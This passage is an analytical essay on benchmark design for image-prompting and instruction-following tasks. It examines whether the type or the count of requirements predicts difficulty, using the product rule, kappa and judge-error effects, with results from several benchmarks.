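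Some labels are also debatable. The benchmark labels the hotel brief's ban on people as semantic negation and the comic's ban on speech bubbles as a hard constraint, although both name something that must not appear. According to the appendix, the hotel's bans concern which concepts should be absent, but a speech bubble is a concept too. By the benchmark's own rule, a constrained task has three or four types of semantic primitive. The published analysis of the comic lists only two, and counting the ban on speech bubbles as semantic negation would bring it to three.

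The obvious remedy is to have two people label every task separately and to publish how often they agree. Plain percentages flatter a label that applies to nearly every task, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of tasks on which the two readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree in 90 percent of tasks on whether a type is present. If each reader finds the type in half of the tasks, kappa is 0.80. If each finds it in 90 percent of them, chance would produce 82 percent agreement, and kappa falls to 0.44. Kappa can understate agreement. When Ghosh and colleagues compared their software with human judges, kappa was close to zero for single objects, mainly because almost every picture was correct. It seems best to publish both $p_o$ and kappa for each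 type.

### When the intent is a picture

Imitation tasks use only six of the nine primitives. *AtelierEval* drops audience intent, semantic negation and hard constraints, because a prompter can't reliably infer them from a picture.

If the target were a finished image, prompters would have to guess some of the requirements behind it, and marking them on those points would reward lucky guesses. A hotel print might show mountains without people because the client banned people or because nobody happened to be there. The same print might suit a luxury hotel or a hiking magazine. A comic in four colours might follow a strict palette rule, or the artist might just have liked those four.

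The primitives that remain can mean different things in different tasks. One target picture shows a cloud above a round platform in still water, surrounded by arches. Its analysis includes quantity but doesn't emphasise exact counts, and describes the repeated arches and stepping stones as "soft quantity cues". In the comic strip, quantity means exactly four panels.

Labelling a picture also depends more on the reader. The analysis of the cloud picture lists a glass pedestal under the cloud and a path of stepping stones, which probably appear in the picture's checklist as a thin line between the cloud and the platform, and small discs in the water.

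Imitation and constrained scores therefore differ partly because the tasks differ in content. GPT-5.2 did much better on imitation tasks with most image models, possibly because these tasks contain no bans and no rules for the whole picture.

### One type, many levels of difficulty

Tasks of the same type vary widely in difficulty, which is one problem with treating the types themselves as a difficulty scale, for example by ranking text as harder than colour or abstract moods as harder than plain objects. The appendix to *AtelierEval* describes this variation, contrasting a simple emotional word with a highly abstract aesthetic aim, and a broad audience with a very specific cultural group. The experts tried to avoid putting several hard examples into one task, so they must have judged informally which ones were hard.

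Counting tasks also vary in difficulty. GenEval's counting prompts ask for two, three or four of one object. The numeracy prompts of Huang and colleagues go up to eight and often mix objects, as in "one pear and three knives". A score for "counting" could come from either set, and nobody would expect the two scores to match.

The order of difficulty also changes between image models. In 2023, position was much harder than counting for every image model that Ghosh and colleagues tested. The best of them scored 0.66 on counting and 0.13 on position. Among the newer models that Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) compare in *FiRe*, Flux.1 Dev shows the same order, scoring 0.73 on counting and 0.22 on position, but Janus-Pro-7B reverses it, with 0.59 on counting and 0.79 on position. A builder who labelled position tasks "hard" and counting tasks "medium" would have the order wrong for Janus-Pro-7B.

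Most of these prompts are now easy for the best systems. *RAISE* (2026), a method that repeatedly checks and refines pictures, scores 0.95 on counting and 0.94 overall.

Some of the remaining failures are scoring errors. For another such method, *EPIC* (2026) had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 of the method's pictures that the original software had marked wrong, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) call this problem benchmark drift, which happens when image models change but the judge doesn't. Small differences between types on the old benchmark may therefore reflect the software's mistakes, though the reversal for Janus-Pro-7B is probably too large to be explained this way.

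### Models with different weak spots

LIFT provides more recent evidence, from language models that write documents. Each of its 784 tasks gives a topic and a set of constraints, and most also give an outline. In tasks with an outline, each constraint applies to one section, such as a requirement that section 2.1 be in French. The tasks form ten sets that differ in document length, number of constraints, and whether the constraints apply to single sections or the whole text. Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models and ran every task eight times.

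There are nine types of constraint. Programs check five of them: document structure, language, word counts, emoji counts and letter case. A language model judges the other four, which are content, tables, lists and code snippets.

The strongest models are close to perfect on document structure, emoji counts and content. They differ more on tables, lists, code snippets and letter case. On code snippets, Kimi K3 scores 0.98, while the three other frontier models in the main comparison score between 0.73 and 0.83. Yet Kimi K3's average over all tasks with an outline is 0.95, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 0.96. Among the weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls behind on lists and tables, and GPT-5 nano trails the frontier models on every type, most of all on tables and letter case. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that models with similar averages can fail at different things.

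According to the appendix, which covers more models, the frontier models are "largely indistinguishable" by type of challenge, and most of the variation comes from smaller models. Code snippets are the clear exception.

The judge accepted 45 of the 78 responses that human annotators rejected. Content may therefore look easier than it is, because this lenient judge marks it while a strict program marks letter case. But leniency can't explain the low scores on code snippets, since the same judge marks those.

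Where a constraint applies also affects difficulty, whatever its type. In the researchers' comparison of tasks with at most ten constraints in total, all but one of the models scored significantly lower when the constraints covered the whole document than when each covered one section. Sorting constraints only by type, such as "language" or "word count", does not capture this difference.

### A more stable order in code

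Results from the 2025 code benchmark suggest the opposite. Its builders gave six models 1,526 tasks with a single constraint each and found what they call a "clear hierarchy of difficulty" among the nine categories of constraint. The models' average success rate ranged from 73.6 percent for environment, such as using a given language or library, to 33.0 percent for code quality, such as making the code readable. The table shows the percentage of constraints that each of four models satisfied.

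| Category | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 74.8 | 78.9 | 75.7 | 66.9 |
| Code context (fitting existing code) | 78.3 | 75.0 | 78.3 | 60.0 |
| Exemplar (following an example) | 75.4 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 33.8 |
| Algorithm | 63.0 | 61.8 | 69.7 | 42.4 |
| Scenario (suiting a stated use) | 71.7 | 76.7 | 48.3 | 28.3 |
| Coding style | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.6 | 44.2 |
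| Data structure | 50.3 | 55.2 | 52.7 | 41.8 |
| Interface (inputs and outputs) | 51.7 | 51.0 | 49.7 | 39.9 |
| Code quality | 67.0 | 41.0 | 27.0 | 2.0 |

Parts of this order are consistent across models. Environment and code context are among the three easiest categories for all six models, and interface is in the harder half for all of them. Code quality is the hardest or joint hardest for five models, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it is easier than four other categories. Scenario is the second-easiest category for DeepSeek-V3 and the second-hardest for DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company.

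Rank correlation measures how closely two models' orders agree, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It averages about 0.65 over the 15 pairs of models, but ranges from 0.90 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to 0.15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the tiny Qwen3-1.7B. The average hierarchy is therefore a fair guide to only some models.

The explanation for the order in *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* is also doubtful. The paper attributes the high scores to explicit, surface-level constraints and the low ones to abstract or implicit constraints. But its own taxonomy classes code context, one of the easiest categories, as implicit, and data structure, one of the harder ones, as explicit. Without a reason for the order, it is hard to know whether the order would hold for new models, let alone for prompts for images.

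The code results may look more orderly than LIFT's partly because each of these tasks has only one constraint, and partly because the 2025 models failed often enough for large gaps between categories to appear. Those models are long out of date, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern: a few categories are very easy across models, but the difficulty of much of the rest varies from model to model. A benchmark builder could use one of the very easy categories for warm-up tasks with some confidence, after checking it on current prompters. To rank the other categories, the builder would need results from the prompters that the benchmark is for.

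## Using the number of challenges as a measure of difficulty

The number of challenges in a task can help predict its difficulty when the kind of challenge doesn't settle it. A task's challenge load is the number of challenge primitive instances in it, so a brief that asks for four panels, three captions and a red clock has a higher load than one that asks only for the clock. Challenges are easy to count, and every extra requirement is another chance to go wrong. In benchmarks of image and language models, scores mostly fall as the load rises. However, load predicts difficulty well only when a pass means meeting every requirement and the tasks being compared contain similar kinds of challenge.

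### Adding concepts one at a time

*ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu et al., 2024), a benchmark for image models, sets difficulty by the number of concepts in a prompt. Every prompt starts with one object, and level $k$ adds $k$ more concepts. Each added concept has a one in four chance of being another object. Otherwise it is a colour, number, shape, size, texture, style or spatial relation. GPT-4o attaches the concepts to objects, writes a prompt that contains them all, and rejects combinations that make no sense, such as a triangle-shaped cat.

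GPT-4o also grades the pictures, answering one yes-or-no question per concept. For example, a level 2 prompt for four elephants and a zebra gives three questions: whether there are elephants, whether there is a zebra, and whether there are exactly four elephants. The picture scores 1 if all $k+1$ answers are yes and 0 otherwise.

The researchers tested eight image models on 300 prompts at each level of $k$ from 1 to 7. Every model got worse as $k$ rose. DALL-E 3, the best of them, produced a fully correct picture for 83 percent of prompts at level 1, 50 percent at level 3 and 8 percent at level 7.

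Difficulty also depended on which concepts the prompts used, not only on the level. Playground v2.5, another image model in the test, did better with red and green than with brown and black, and better with "in front of" than with "left". Wu and colleagues therefore split the concepts in every category except objects into an easy and a hard half, based on that model's results at level 1, and built an easy and a hard variant of the whole benchmark. The three models they compared on both variants scored higher on the easy one. A description such as "level 3" therefore needs a second label for the concepts used in the prompts.

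The count also leaves out some of what the image model has to draw. For example, a lone chair can't look tiny, so GPT-4o adds another object for comparison, and $k$ does not include that object.

### The product rule

Simple probability gives a baseline for how fast scores should fall. The chance of meeting all $k$ requirements is the chance of meeting the first, times the chance of meeting the second given that the first is met, and so on:

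$$\Pr(\text{all } k) = \Pr(1)\,\Pr(2 \mid 1)\cdots\Pr(k \mid 1,\dots,k-1)$$

If the requirements are independent and each has the same chance $p$, every factor equals $p$, and

$$\Pr(\text{all } k) = p^k$$

The difficulty under a strict pass mark is then $1 - p^k$, the formula used earlier to calculate the failure rates for the hotel print and the comic strip.

ConceptMix reports both the share of single concepts that each model got right and the share of pictures that were fully correct, so the rule is easy to check for DALL-E 3. All columns except the first two are percentages.

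| Level $k$ | Requirements | Single concepts met | Product rule at that rate | Product rule at 92 throughout | Fully correct pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 92 | 85 | 85 | 83 |
| 3 | 4 | 83 | 47 | 72 | 50 |
| 7 | 8 | 71 | 6 | 51 | 8 |

The rule works well with the success rate for single concepts measured at each level, but that rate falls from 92 to 71 percent. If it had stayed at 92 percent, the extra requirements alone would have cut the score at level 7 to 51 percent. The score actually fell to 8 percent because single concepts also went wrong more often.

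Wu and colleagues conclude that each concept is harder to draw when the prompt contains more of them. Part of the decline in the single-concept rate could instead come from the sampling. At level 1, objects make up about 63 percent of the requirements on average, because the starting object is always one of the two. At level 7 they make up only about a third, and the rest are mostly harder requirements such as numbers and positions. But even if DALL-E 3 never missed an object, this shift would lower the single-concept rate only to about 86 percent, assuming the other categories kept their proportions. So most of the decline seems to come from the concepts interfering with each other.

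A possible reason is that image models rarely see such crowded descriptions in training. The researchers sampled captions from LAION, a large collection of pictures and text used to train many image models, and found that they contained 2.75 concept categories on average and never more than six. If that is the cause, the penalty for each added requirement will change as developers change the training data.

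### What can push the result above or below the rule

The product rule is only a baseline, because real requirements differ in difficulty and their failures are often connected.

Differences in success rate between a task's requirements lower the chance of a full pass, and one hard requirement can make a task hard even if the others are easy. Suppose a prompt has three requirements with success rates of 0.99, 0.91 and 0.50. If all three had the average rate of 0.80, the product would be $0.80^3$, or 0.51, but the product of the actual rates is 0.45.

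Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. If half of the three-requirement prompts have a success rate of 0.95 per requirement and the other half have a rate of 0.65, the average is again 0.80. But the share of prompts fully met is 0.57 rather than 0.51, because the misses are concentrated in the harder half.

Misses also cluster within pictures. If a prompt asks for three pink pigs and the picture has no pigs, the number and the colour are wrong too. For a given total of misses, this clustering leaves more pictures with no misses.

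### One hundred prompts at every level

GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues' replacement for GenEval, provides a cleaner test of the count as a measure of difficulty. They call each object, attribute, relation or number in a prompt an atom. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms, and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five, since "a" doesn't count. There are 100 prompts at each level from three to ten atoms. The prompts come from templates, so their requirements are known in advance.

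Human annotators checked the pictures for half of the prompts, atom by atom. The table compares their results for two image models with the product rule's predictions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image met 84.4 percent of all atoms and Flux.1-dev met 67.0 percent. The predictions use those rates. The other figures are the percentage of prompts fully met.

| Atoms | Gemini, product rule | Gemini, actual | Flux.1-dev, product rule | Flux.1-dev, actual |
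|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 58 | 30 | 48 |
| 4 | 51 | 58 | 20 | 28 |
| 5 | 43 | 42 | 14 | 16 |
| 6 | 36 | 36 | 9 | 26 |
| 7 | 31 | 18 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 26 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 22 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 36 | 31 | 11 | 15 |

Each actual figure is based on about 50 pictures, so small rises such as Gemini's from 18 to 20 percent are not meaningful. The overall decline and the shortfall on long prompts are both clear. Gemini met 13.5 percent of prompts with seven or more atoms, while the rule predicts 24 percent. As with DALL-E 3, each requirement seems to become harder to meet as the number of requirements grows. Flux.1-dev still passes more prompts overall than the rule predicts, because it does better than predicted on short prompts, which account for nearly all of its passes.

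The templates also change the mix of atoms as prompts get longer. A prompt can have at most three objects, three attributes, three numbers and two relations, or eleven atoms in all. A ten-atom prompt leaves out only one of these, so at least four of its atoms are numbers or relations, while a three-atom prompt has at most one. Numbers and relations were harder than objects for every model in the study, so longer prompts are harder because of the types of atoms they contain as well as how many they contain.

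For Gemini, this explains little of the shortfall. *EPIC* reproduces a ten-atom prompt for "two stone motorcycles behind six green rabbits behind a black violin". If we multiply Gemini's success rates for the ten atoms (99 percent for each object, 91 for each attribute, and 70 for each number or position), the predicted chance of a fully correct picture is 18 percent. Gemini's actual rate on ten-atom prompts was 4 percent.

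The same rates show that sorting prompts by their number of atoms can put them in the wrong order of difficulty. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms and a predicted pass rate of 63 percent. "A pink pig, a green sheep and a lion" has five atoms but a predicted pass rate of 81 percent, because it contains no numbers.

### A worked example and a misleading average

In the *EPIC* results, FLUX.2-Klein-9B, a 2026 image model, scores 79.06 percent on single requirements and 34.16 percent on whole prompts when it makes one picture per prompt. GenEval 2 has equal numbers of prompts at every level, so the product rule predicts

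$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=3}^{10} 0.7906^k \approx 0.250$$

or 25 percent. It is tempting to put the extra nine points down to misses that cluster in some prompts. Some of the gap may well come from clustering, but the scoring method probably explains more of it.

The 34.16 percent is not the share of prompts fully met. It is an average of scores from Soft-TIFA, the automatic marking method that Kamath and colleagues designed for the benchmark. A model that can read pictures gives the probability $q_i$ that requirement $i$ is met, and the method combines the probabilities for each prompt in two ways:

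$$\mathrm{AM} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i, \qquad \mathrm{GM} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} q_i\right)^{1/k}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) represents success on single requirements, and the geometric mean (GM) represents success on the whole prompt. Both are then averaged over all prompts.

Judges are rarely certain enough to answer exactly 0 or 1. If they always did, GM would be 1 for a fully correct picture and 0 for any other, and its average would be the share of prompts fully met. Suppose a picture misses one requirement, and the judge gives that requirement a probability of 0.01 and all the others 1. GM is then 0.22 with three requirements and 0.63 with ten, because a tenth root raises a small number much more than a cube root does. A failed picture can therefore score above 0.5, and scores are inflated most on the prompts with the most requirements.

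Human judgements also support this, since all eight image models in the GenEval 2 study have a GM score higher than the percentage of prompts that people judged fully correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 44.6 by GM and 31.0 by human judgement. Qwen-Image, whose automatic scores of 80.8 and 33.8 are close to those of FLUX.2-Klein-9B, scores 26.8 by human judgement. If the same correction applies to FLUX.2-Klein-9B, that model fully meets around 27 percent of the prompts, close to the 25 percent that the product rule predicts.

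The averaging also understates how much the number of atoms adds to difficulty. FLUX.2-Klein-9B's GM score falls from 63.2 at three atoms to 17.2 at ten. Human judges passed 58 percent of Qwen-Image's pictures at three atoms and 2 percent at ten.

The steepness of the decline also depends on whether the first picture is refined. The *EPIC* method, which refines each picture with up to 32 runs of the image model, raises the GM score from 63 to 89 at three atoms and from 17 to 48 at ten. Long prompts benefit most in relative terms, so the count should matter less in a benchmark that allows such corrections.

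### Flat scores for single constraints, falling scores for tasks

Language models that follow written instructions show the same gap between parts and wholes, but the product rule fits some of these results poorly.

For *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 1,245 conversations in which a user states one to three constraints on the form of the final answer, such as using a keyword a set number of times. A program checks each constraint. To make sure the tasks were possible, the researchers had a strong model try each one up to eight times and kept the task only if at least one answer satisfied every constraint.

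Across 14 models, the average task pass rate falls from 33.4 percent with one constraint to 20.5 percent with two and 12.5 percent with three, while the pass rate for individual constraints stays between 33.4 and 40.1 percent. Xu and colleagues conclude that additional constraints only raise the chance of missing at least one, and do not make each one harder to satisfy.

That is the logic of the product rule, but its predictions are too low. Even at 40.1 percent per constraint, the rule predicts 16 percent for two constraints and 6 percent for three, about half the actual figure. Averaging strong and weak models together would account for some of the gap, but not all of it, because most individual models also kept about a third of their single-constraint pass rate on three-constraint tasks. A model that passes 16.4 percent of single-constraint tasks would then pass about 5 percent of three-constraint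 tasks, whereas the rule predicts 0.4 percent.

Each added constraint leaves about 61 percent of the previous pass rate. A simple way to get this pattern is to suppose that an average model has no chance on 45 percent of the tasks and meets each constraint 61 percent of the time on the rest:

$$0.55 \times 0.61^k = 0.335,\; 0.205,\; 0.125 \quad \text{for } k = 1, 2, 3$$

These match the reported averages almost exactly. The same assumption puts the pass rate for single constraints at a constant 33.5 percent, near the lower end of the reported range. Two adjustable numbers can easily fit three averages, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how much clustering is needed to explain the results. The filter may have added to the clustering, because it kept a set of three constraints only if all three could be met together, which probably removed many of the hardest combinations.

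The second part of the benchmark uses criteria for content and manner, such as staying in character as a tour guide, and language models judge most of them. The average pass rate there is 75.7 percent for tasks with one to three criteria and 28.3 percent for tasks with 15 to 20. A task with at least 15 of these criteria is therefore about as hard as a task with one or two of the constraints on form. The number of user turns is an even worse guide to difficulty, because between four and ten turns it had no detectable effect on how often models satisfied a constraint.

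### When five constraints are easier than four

*VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested ten models on 306 instructions about short videos. The instructions draw on 40 types of constraint, covering content, format, style and structure. On average, the models fully satisfied 57.1 percent of the instructions with two constraints and 7.5 percent of those with eight, although only 12 instructions have eight.

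Gemini 3 Pro, however, does better with five constraints than with four. The four-constraint instructions contain more requirements that depend on understanding the video, such as summarising it, including particular details or choosing the right option. The five-constraint instructions more often specify plain text, bulleted lists or tone, which the model handles more reliably. Two open models, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and InternVL3.5-14B, show similar reversals. Nothing suggests that adding a fifth constraint helps, since the two groups differ in the kinds of constraint they contain.

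The product rule predicts results for the benchmark as a whole quite well. The published failure counts imply an average of about five constraints per instruction. Gemini 3 Pro satisfies 86.6 percent of single constraints, so the rule predicts that it will fully satisfy 48 percent of instructions. It actually satisfies 52.9 percent. For GPT-5.4, the rule predicts 50 percent and the actual figure is 52.0 percent. The rule can therefore predict the average closely even while the count puts neighbouring groups of tasks in the wrong order of difficulty.

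Xu, Wu and Chang also compared success on constraints in instructions with at most three constraints and in instructions with at least six. Success fell from 90 to 70 percent for writing an exact number of sentences, and from 80 to 61 percent for producing a valid table in CSV, a plain-text format. But it rose from 22 to 30 percent for summarising the video, and from 35 to 53 percent for leaving out specified content. The two groups contain different instructions, so the rises probably reflect easier videos or wording. The comparison still suggests that some constraints are hard regardless of how many others accompany them, while others are easy alone but harder in combination, a difference that a count of constraints does not capture.

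### Whose difficulty the count measures

In ConceptMix and GenEval 2, the prompt already states every requirement, and the difficulty lies in drawing them. A prompting benchmark adds an earlier step, because the prompter has to get each requirement into the prompt. If the prompter includes a requirement with probability $a$ and the image model then draws it with probability $b$, the product rule becomes

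$$\Pr(\text{all } k) = (ab)^k = a^k\, b^k$$

Suppose that one prompter includes 99 percent of requirements and another 95 percent. With ten requirements, the first writes a complete prompt 90 percent of the time and the second 60 percent. If the image model correctly draws 80 percent of the requirements in a prompt, 10 percent of the first prompter's pictures are fully correct and 6 percent of the second's, so the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 4. With an image model that draws 98 percent, the shares are 74 and 49 percent. Adding requirements can therefore make a task much harder without making it a better test of prompting, unless the image model is strong or the benchmark also scores the prompts.

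Better wording can raise $b$ too. When GPT-4o expanded the GenEval 2 prompts into longer descriptions, the share that Flux.1-dev fully met rose from 15.3 to 29.5 percent, by human judgement. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it rose only from 31.0 to 32.3 percent. So the same ten requirements may leave a lot of room for prompting skill with one image model and very little with another.

For a vague brief, even the count is doubtful. One reader could reasonably count "majesty" as a single requirement, and another could count five.

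### When a count is good enough

Whether the number of requirements should affect difficulty depends on how the task is marked. If the score is the share of checklist items met, as in *AtelierEval*'s objective score, the expected score under the product rule's assumptions is $p$, whether the task has six items or 21. With a lenient pass mark, a task with a longer checklist can even be easier to pass, as with the hotel print and the comic strip. A higher count reliably means a harder task only when missing one requirement fails the task, or when extra requirements interfere with each other.

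Strict marking also compounds judging errors. A judge that wrongly rejects 2 percent of the requirements that a picture meets will fail 15 percent of perfect pictures with eight requirements, and 35 percent of those with 21. In ConceptMix, GPT-4o and another judge, Deepseek-vl-7b-chat, passed 83 and 90 percent of DALL-E 3's pictures at level 1. At level 7 they passed 8 and 18 percent, a much larger relative gap. Some of the apparent difficulty of long tasks may therefore come from judging errors.

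The number of challenges is most reliable as a measure of difficulty when the tasks are versions of the same brief. For example, a builder could write versions with two, four and eight objects that each need a specific colour, and keep the image model and judge the same. The versions with more objects should then be harder for nearly every prompter. The count is less reliable for comparing a poster that has eight coloured objects with a comic strip that has five exact captions, because it doesn't measure how hard a caption is to get right compared with a colour.

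Within such a family, extra requirements can also help tell prompters apart. If one prompter meets 95 percent of requirements and another 90 percent, their pass rates differ by 5 points on a task with one requirement. The gap is widest at 13 requirements, where the pass rates are 51 and 25 percent, and then shrinks as both approach zero. Extra requirements magnify small improvements in the same way. In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained an image model on criticism of its own pictures. Its success on single GenEval 2 requirements rose from 81.7 to 83.2 percent, a relative gain of 2 percent, while its GM score rose from 32.6 to 35.5, a relative gain of 9 percent.

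A small trial can show whether a count works for a given set of tasks. Taking logarithms of the product rule gives

$$\log \Pr(\text{all } k) = k \log p$$

so the logarithm of the pass rate, plotted against the number of requirements, should fall on a straight line that starts from zero. A line that bends downwards suggests that requirements interfere or that the longer tasks contain harder types. A straight line that starts well below zero, as ComplexIF's averages do, suggests that some tasks are nearly hopeless for the people or models in the trial, however few requirements they have. If points at the same count are widely scattered, the builder should drop the count as a difficulty score and report the pass rates instead.

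## Balancing challenges without a difficulty model

A count of challenges may be a poor difficulty score, but benchmark builders can still use it to keep tasks similar. In *AtelierEval*, experts gave the tasks in each category a similar number of challenges, avoided putting several very hard ones into one task, and tried out every task before accepting it. This produced a varied benchmark with few extreme tasks, but the tasks aren't equally difficult. Two categories have almost the same average challenge load but get very different scores, and people and language models differ on which of the two is harder.

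### The construction rules

Three experts wrote the tasks, each with at least three years of research experience in image generation. They worked from a formula for each category. For an open-ended task it is

$$t = \Big(N,\; \sum_i n_i S_i,\; A\Big), \qquad 6 \le n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + n_4 \le 10$$

where $N$ is the brief with all its background detail, $n_i$ is the number of instances of semantic primitive $S_i$, and $A$ is the set of subject and style tags. The sum is simply a list of ingredients.

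Even this rule leaves room for interpretation. The hotel brief has six cues if "premium and peaceful" counts as one and the ban on people, roads and buildings counts as another. It has nine if each quality and each banned item counts separately, so two careful readers could reach counts near opposite ends of the permitted range.

Constrained tasks combine a short description with a structured list of requirements. Each task uses three or four of the four semantic primitives, normally once each, and three to five of the five constraint primitives. The formula doesn't cap the total number of constraints, but the finished tasks have 10 to 18.

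An imitation task has a checklist of 10 to 20 items taken from the target picture. The experts edited the pictures first, for example by adding or removing objects and lettering, so they could directly adjust how much there was to reproduce.

The table shows the loads that resulted, with the range in brackets.

| Category | Semantic instances per task | Constraint instances per task | Average total |
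|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 8.2 (6–10) | 0 | 8.2 |
| Constrained | 3.7 (3–4) | 12.7 (10–18) | 16.4 |
| Imitation | 4.3 (3–7) | 12.4 (7–16) | 16.7 |

Open-ended tasks have about half the load of the others, so the balance doesn't extend to all three categories. The rules mainly keep tasks comparable within a category, and even there the limits are loose, since a constrained task could have 13 to 22 challenges.

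The published summary also totals the constraint instances without breaking them down by primitive, so a task with ten captions, one colour and one position has the same constraint load as a task with twelve instances spread evenly across primitives.

### Deciding which challenges are very hard

A limit on the total would still allow a task made up entirely of very demanding challenges, so the experts avoided giving an open-ended task several cues that are hard to visualise, a constrained task too many strict requirements, or an imitation target too many ambiguous or tiny details.

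The rule is sensible, but it relies on the three experts' informal judgements of difficulty. The published procedure doesn't include their ratings or a cut-off for how many very hard challenges are too many. So the benchmark does depend on a model of difficulty, but because that model exists only in the experts' judgement, another team couldn't reproduce it, and nobody can check whether the experts were equally strict in all three categories.

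Recording those judgements would have taken little effort. Each expert could mark every challenge as ordinary or very hard before anyone attempts the task, and the builder could publish the marks and the maximum number of very hard challenges allowed per task.

In places, *AtelierEval* also claims more for the balance than its limitations section allows. It says the participants' website gives "consistent difficulty" across randomly drawn tasks, and it describes matching the validation set to the benchmark's distribution of difficulty. Without a measure of difficulty, these statements can only be about categories and loads.

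### Different acceptance tests

Two experts independently tried every task, but what they had to achieve depended on the category.

For an open-ended task, both experts had to find the intent clear, and all four image models had to produce pictures that broadly matched it within several tries. For an imitation task, each expert had to produce at least one picture that met every item on the checklist. For a constrained task, the experts had to agree that the description was unambiguous and the requirements didn't conflict. Each type of constraint, such as captions or colours, also had to be met in at least one picture, but they didn't all have to be met in the same one.

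The last two tests can give very different results for the same task. Suppose a task has five types of constraint, a picture satisfies each type 40 percent of the time, independently of the others, and two experts make 20 pictures each. Each expert will almost certainly satisfy every type at least once, so the task passes the constrained test. But the chance that an expert makes a picture that satisfies all five types at once is only 19 percent, and the chance that both experts do is about 3 percent, so the task would nearly always fail the imitation test.

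All three tests show that a task is possible, but not that it is easy. The experts could look at a picture and try again, while prompters in the benchmark get a single attempt.

*AtelierEval* also doesn't specify which image models the experts used for the imitation test. The choice matters because some targets may be reproducible with the best image model but not with the oldest. No prompter in the study met more than 41.7 percent of the imitation checklist items with SDXL.

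### What balancing achieves

The clearest benefit is coverage. Every constrained task has at least three of the five constraint types, so each type appears in an average of at least 72 of the 120 tasks. A prompter who is good at colours but bad at the other types can't do well on such a set. One type can still supply most of the requirements within a task.

Balancing also makes the test fairer to people who receive different tasks. Each participant did only ten constrained tasks. The experts kept constraint loads within a limited range, so the average load of a random set of ten typically differs from the overall average by only about one challenge. Without limits, one participant might have received mostly two-colour logos and another mostly crowded infographics.

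The third benefit is diagnosis, since a builder can see where failures occur when every type is well represented. But too much balance can make diagnosis harder. The average constrained task contains 3.7 of the four semantic types, so each type appears in about 111 of the 120 tasks. To measure how much banning an object lowers the score, a builder would want to compare tasks with and without a ban, but there may be only about nine without one. A benchmark meant for diagnosis needs some tasks that deliberately leave out a type, or a separate score for each challenge.

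### When equal counts mean equal difficulty

Equal counts mean equal difficulty only if every challenge is equally hard and the challenges don't affect each other.

Let $w_j$ be the chance that a given prompter, using a given image model, misses one instance of primitive $j$. This is the primitive's weight. If a task has $n_j$ instances of each primitive and the checklist has one item per instance, then

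$$\text{expected misses} = \sum_j n_j w_j, \qquad \text{expected score} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j n_j w_j}{\sum_j n_j}$$

In this invented example, two tasks each have a load of four. The weights are 0.05 for a colour, 0.10 for a position and 0.30 for a caption.

| Task | Colours | Positions | Captions | Expected misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 94% |
| Menu | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.95 | 76% |

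The menu produces almost four times as many misses as the poster. If another image model were good at lettering and bad at colour, those two weights would swap. The poster's expected score would drop to 75 percent and the menu's would rise to 89 percent, making the poster the harder task even though the loads are still equal.

If a score is the share of items met and all the weights are the same, the score doesn't depend on the load, as under the product rule, so balancing the load is unnecessary. If the weights differ, balancing the load isn't enough.

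Challenges affect each other, as the comic strip shows. The blue shirt counts as one attribute whether the strip has one panel or four. If an image model gets the shirt right in 95 percent of panels, and each panel is independent, it gets all four right only 81 percent of the time. Going from one panel to four therefore raises the shirt's weight from 0.05 to 0.19. One mistake can also make several items fail. If the fourth panel were missing, the strip would fail seven or eight of its 21 items, including the final caption and the exact number of panels.

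One real example from the constrained set is a café banner, which had to be a 1950s-style advertisement in red and cream only, with the words "Fresh Coffee" in the centre. Using a prompt written by Gemini 3 Pro, Flux.1 Pro produced a full-colour image resembling a film still. A realistic scene can hardly keep to two colours, so the style and palette failures were probably linked.

Some interactions come from the image model's limits. SDXL processes at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and may cut off the rest of a prompt. A requirement near the end of a long prompt can then fail even though the same words would have worked in a short one.

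With nine primitives, a full model of these effects would require estimating 45 numbers for every combination of prompter group and image model, one for each primitive and one for each of the 36 possible pairs. Builders can estimate weights from results, but many understandably prefer to count primitives.

Equal weighting is also common outside image generation. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) scores its problems on four features: the number of observed variables, the number of hidden ones, and the form of two equations. It adds these scores to get a total from 0 to 11 and divides the totals into five tiers, from trivial to very hard. The mix of tiers shows no statistically detectable difference across the five subject areas ($p = 0.44$). This comparison covers only the structure of the problems, so models could still fail twice as often in one subject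 as in another.

### Evidence that the weights differ

The best recent evidence comes from *Imag-Eval* (Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque, 2026), a benchmark of 1,140 prompts that vary in the number of objects and the combination of requirements. People checked the pictures, and on prompts that combined every skill, Gemini 3.1 Flash missed 30 percent of the counts and 2 percent of the emotions requested for characters. DALL-E 3 missed 58 percent of the counts and 72 percent of the emotions. An emotion should therefore weigh much less than a count with Gemini and more than a count with DALL-E 3. Each combination of skills has only about ten prompts, so small differences mean little, but the differences here are very large.

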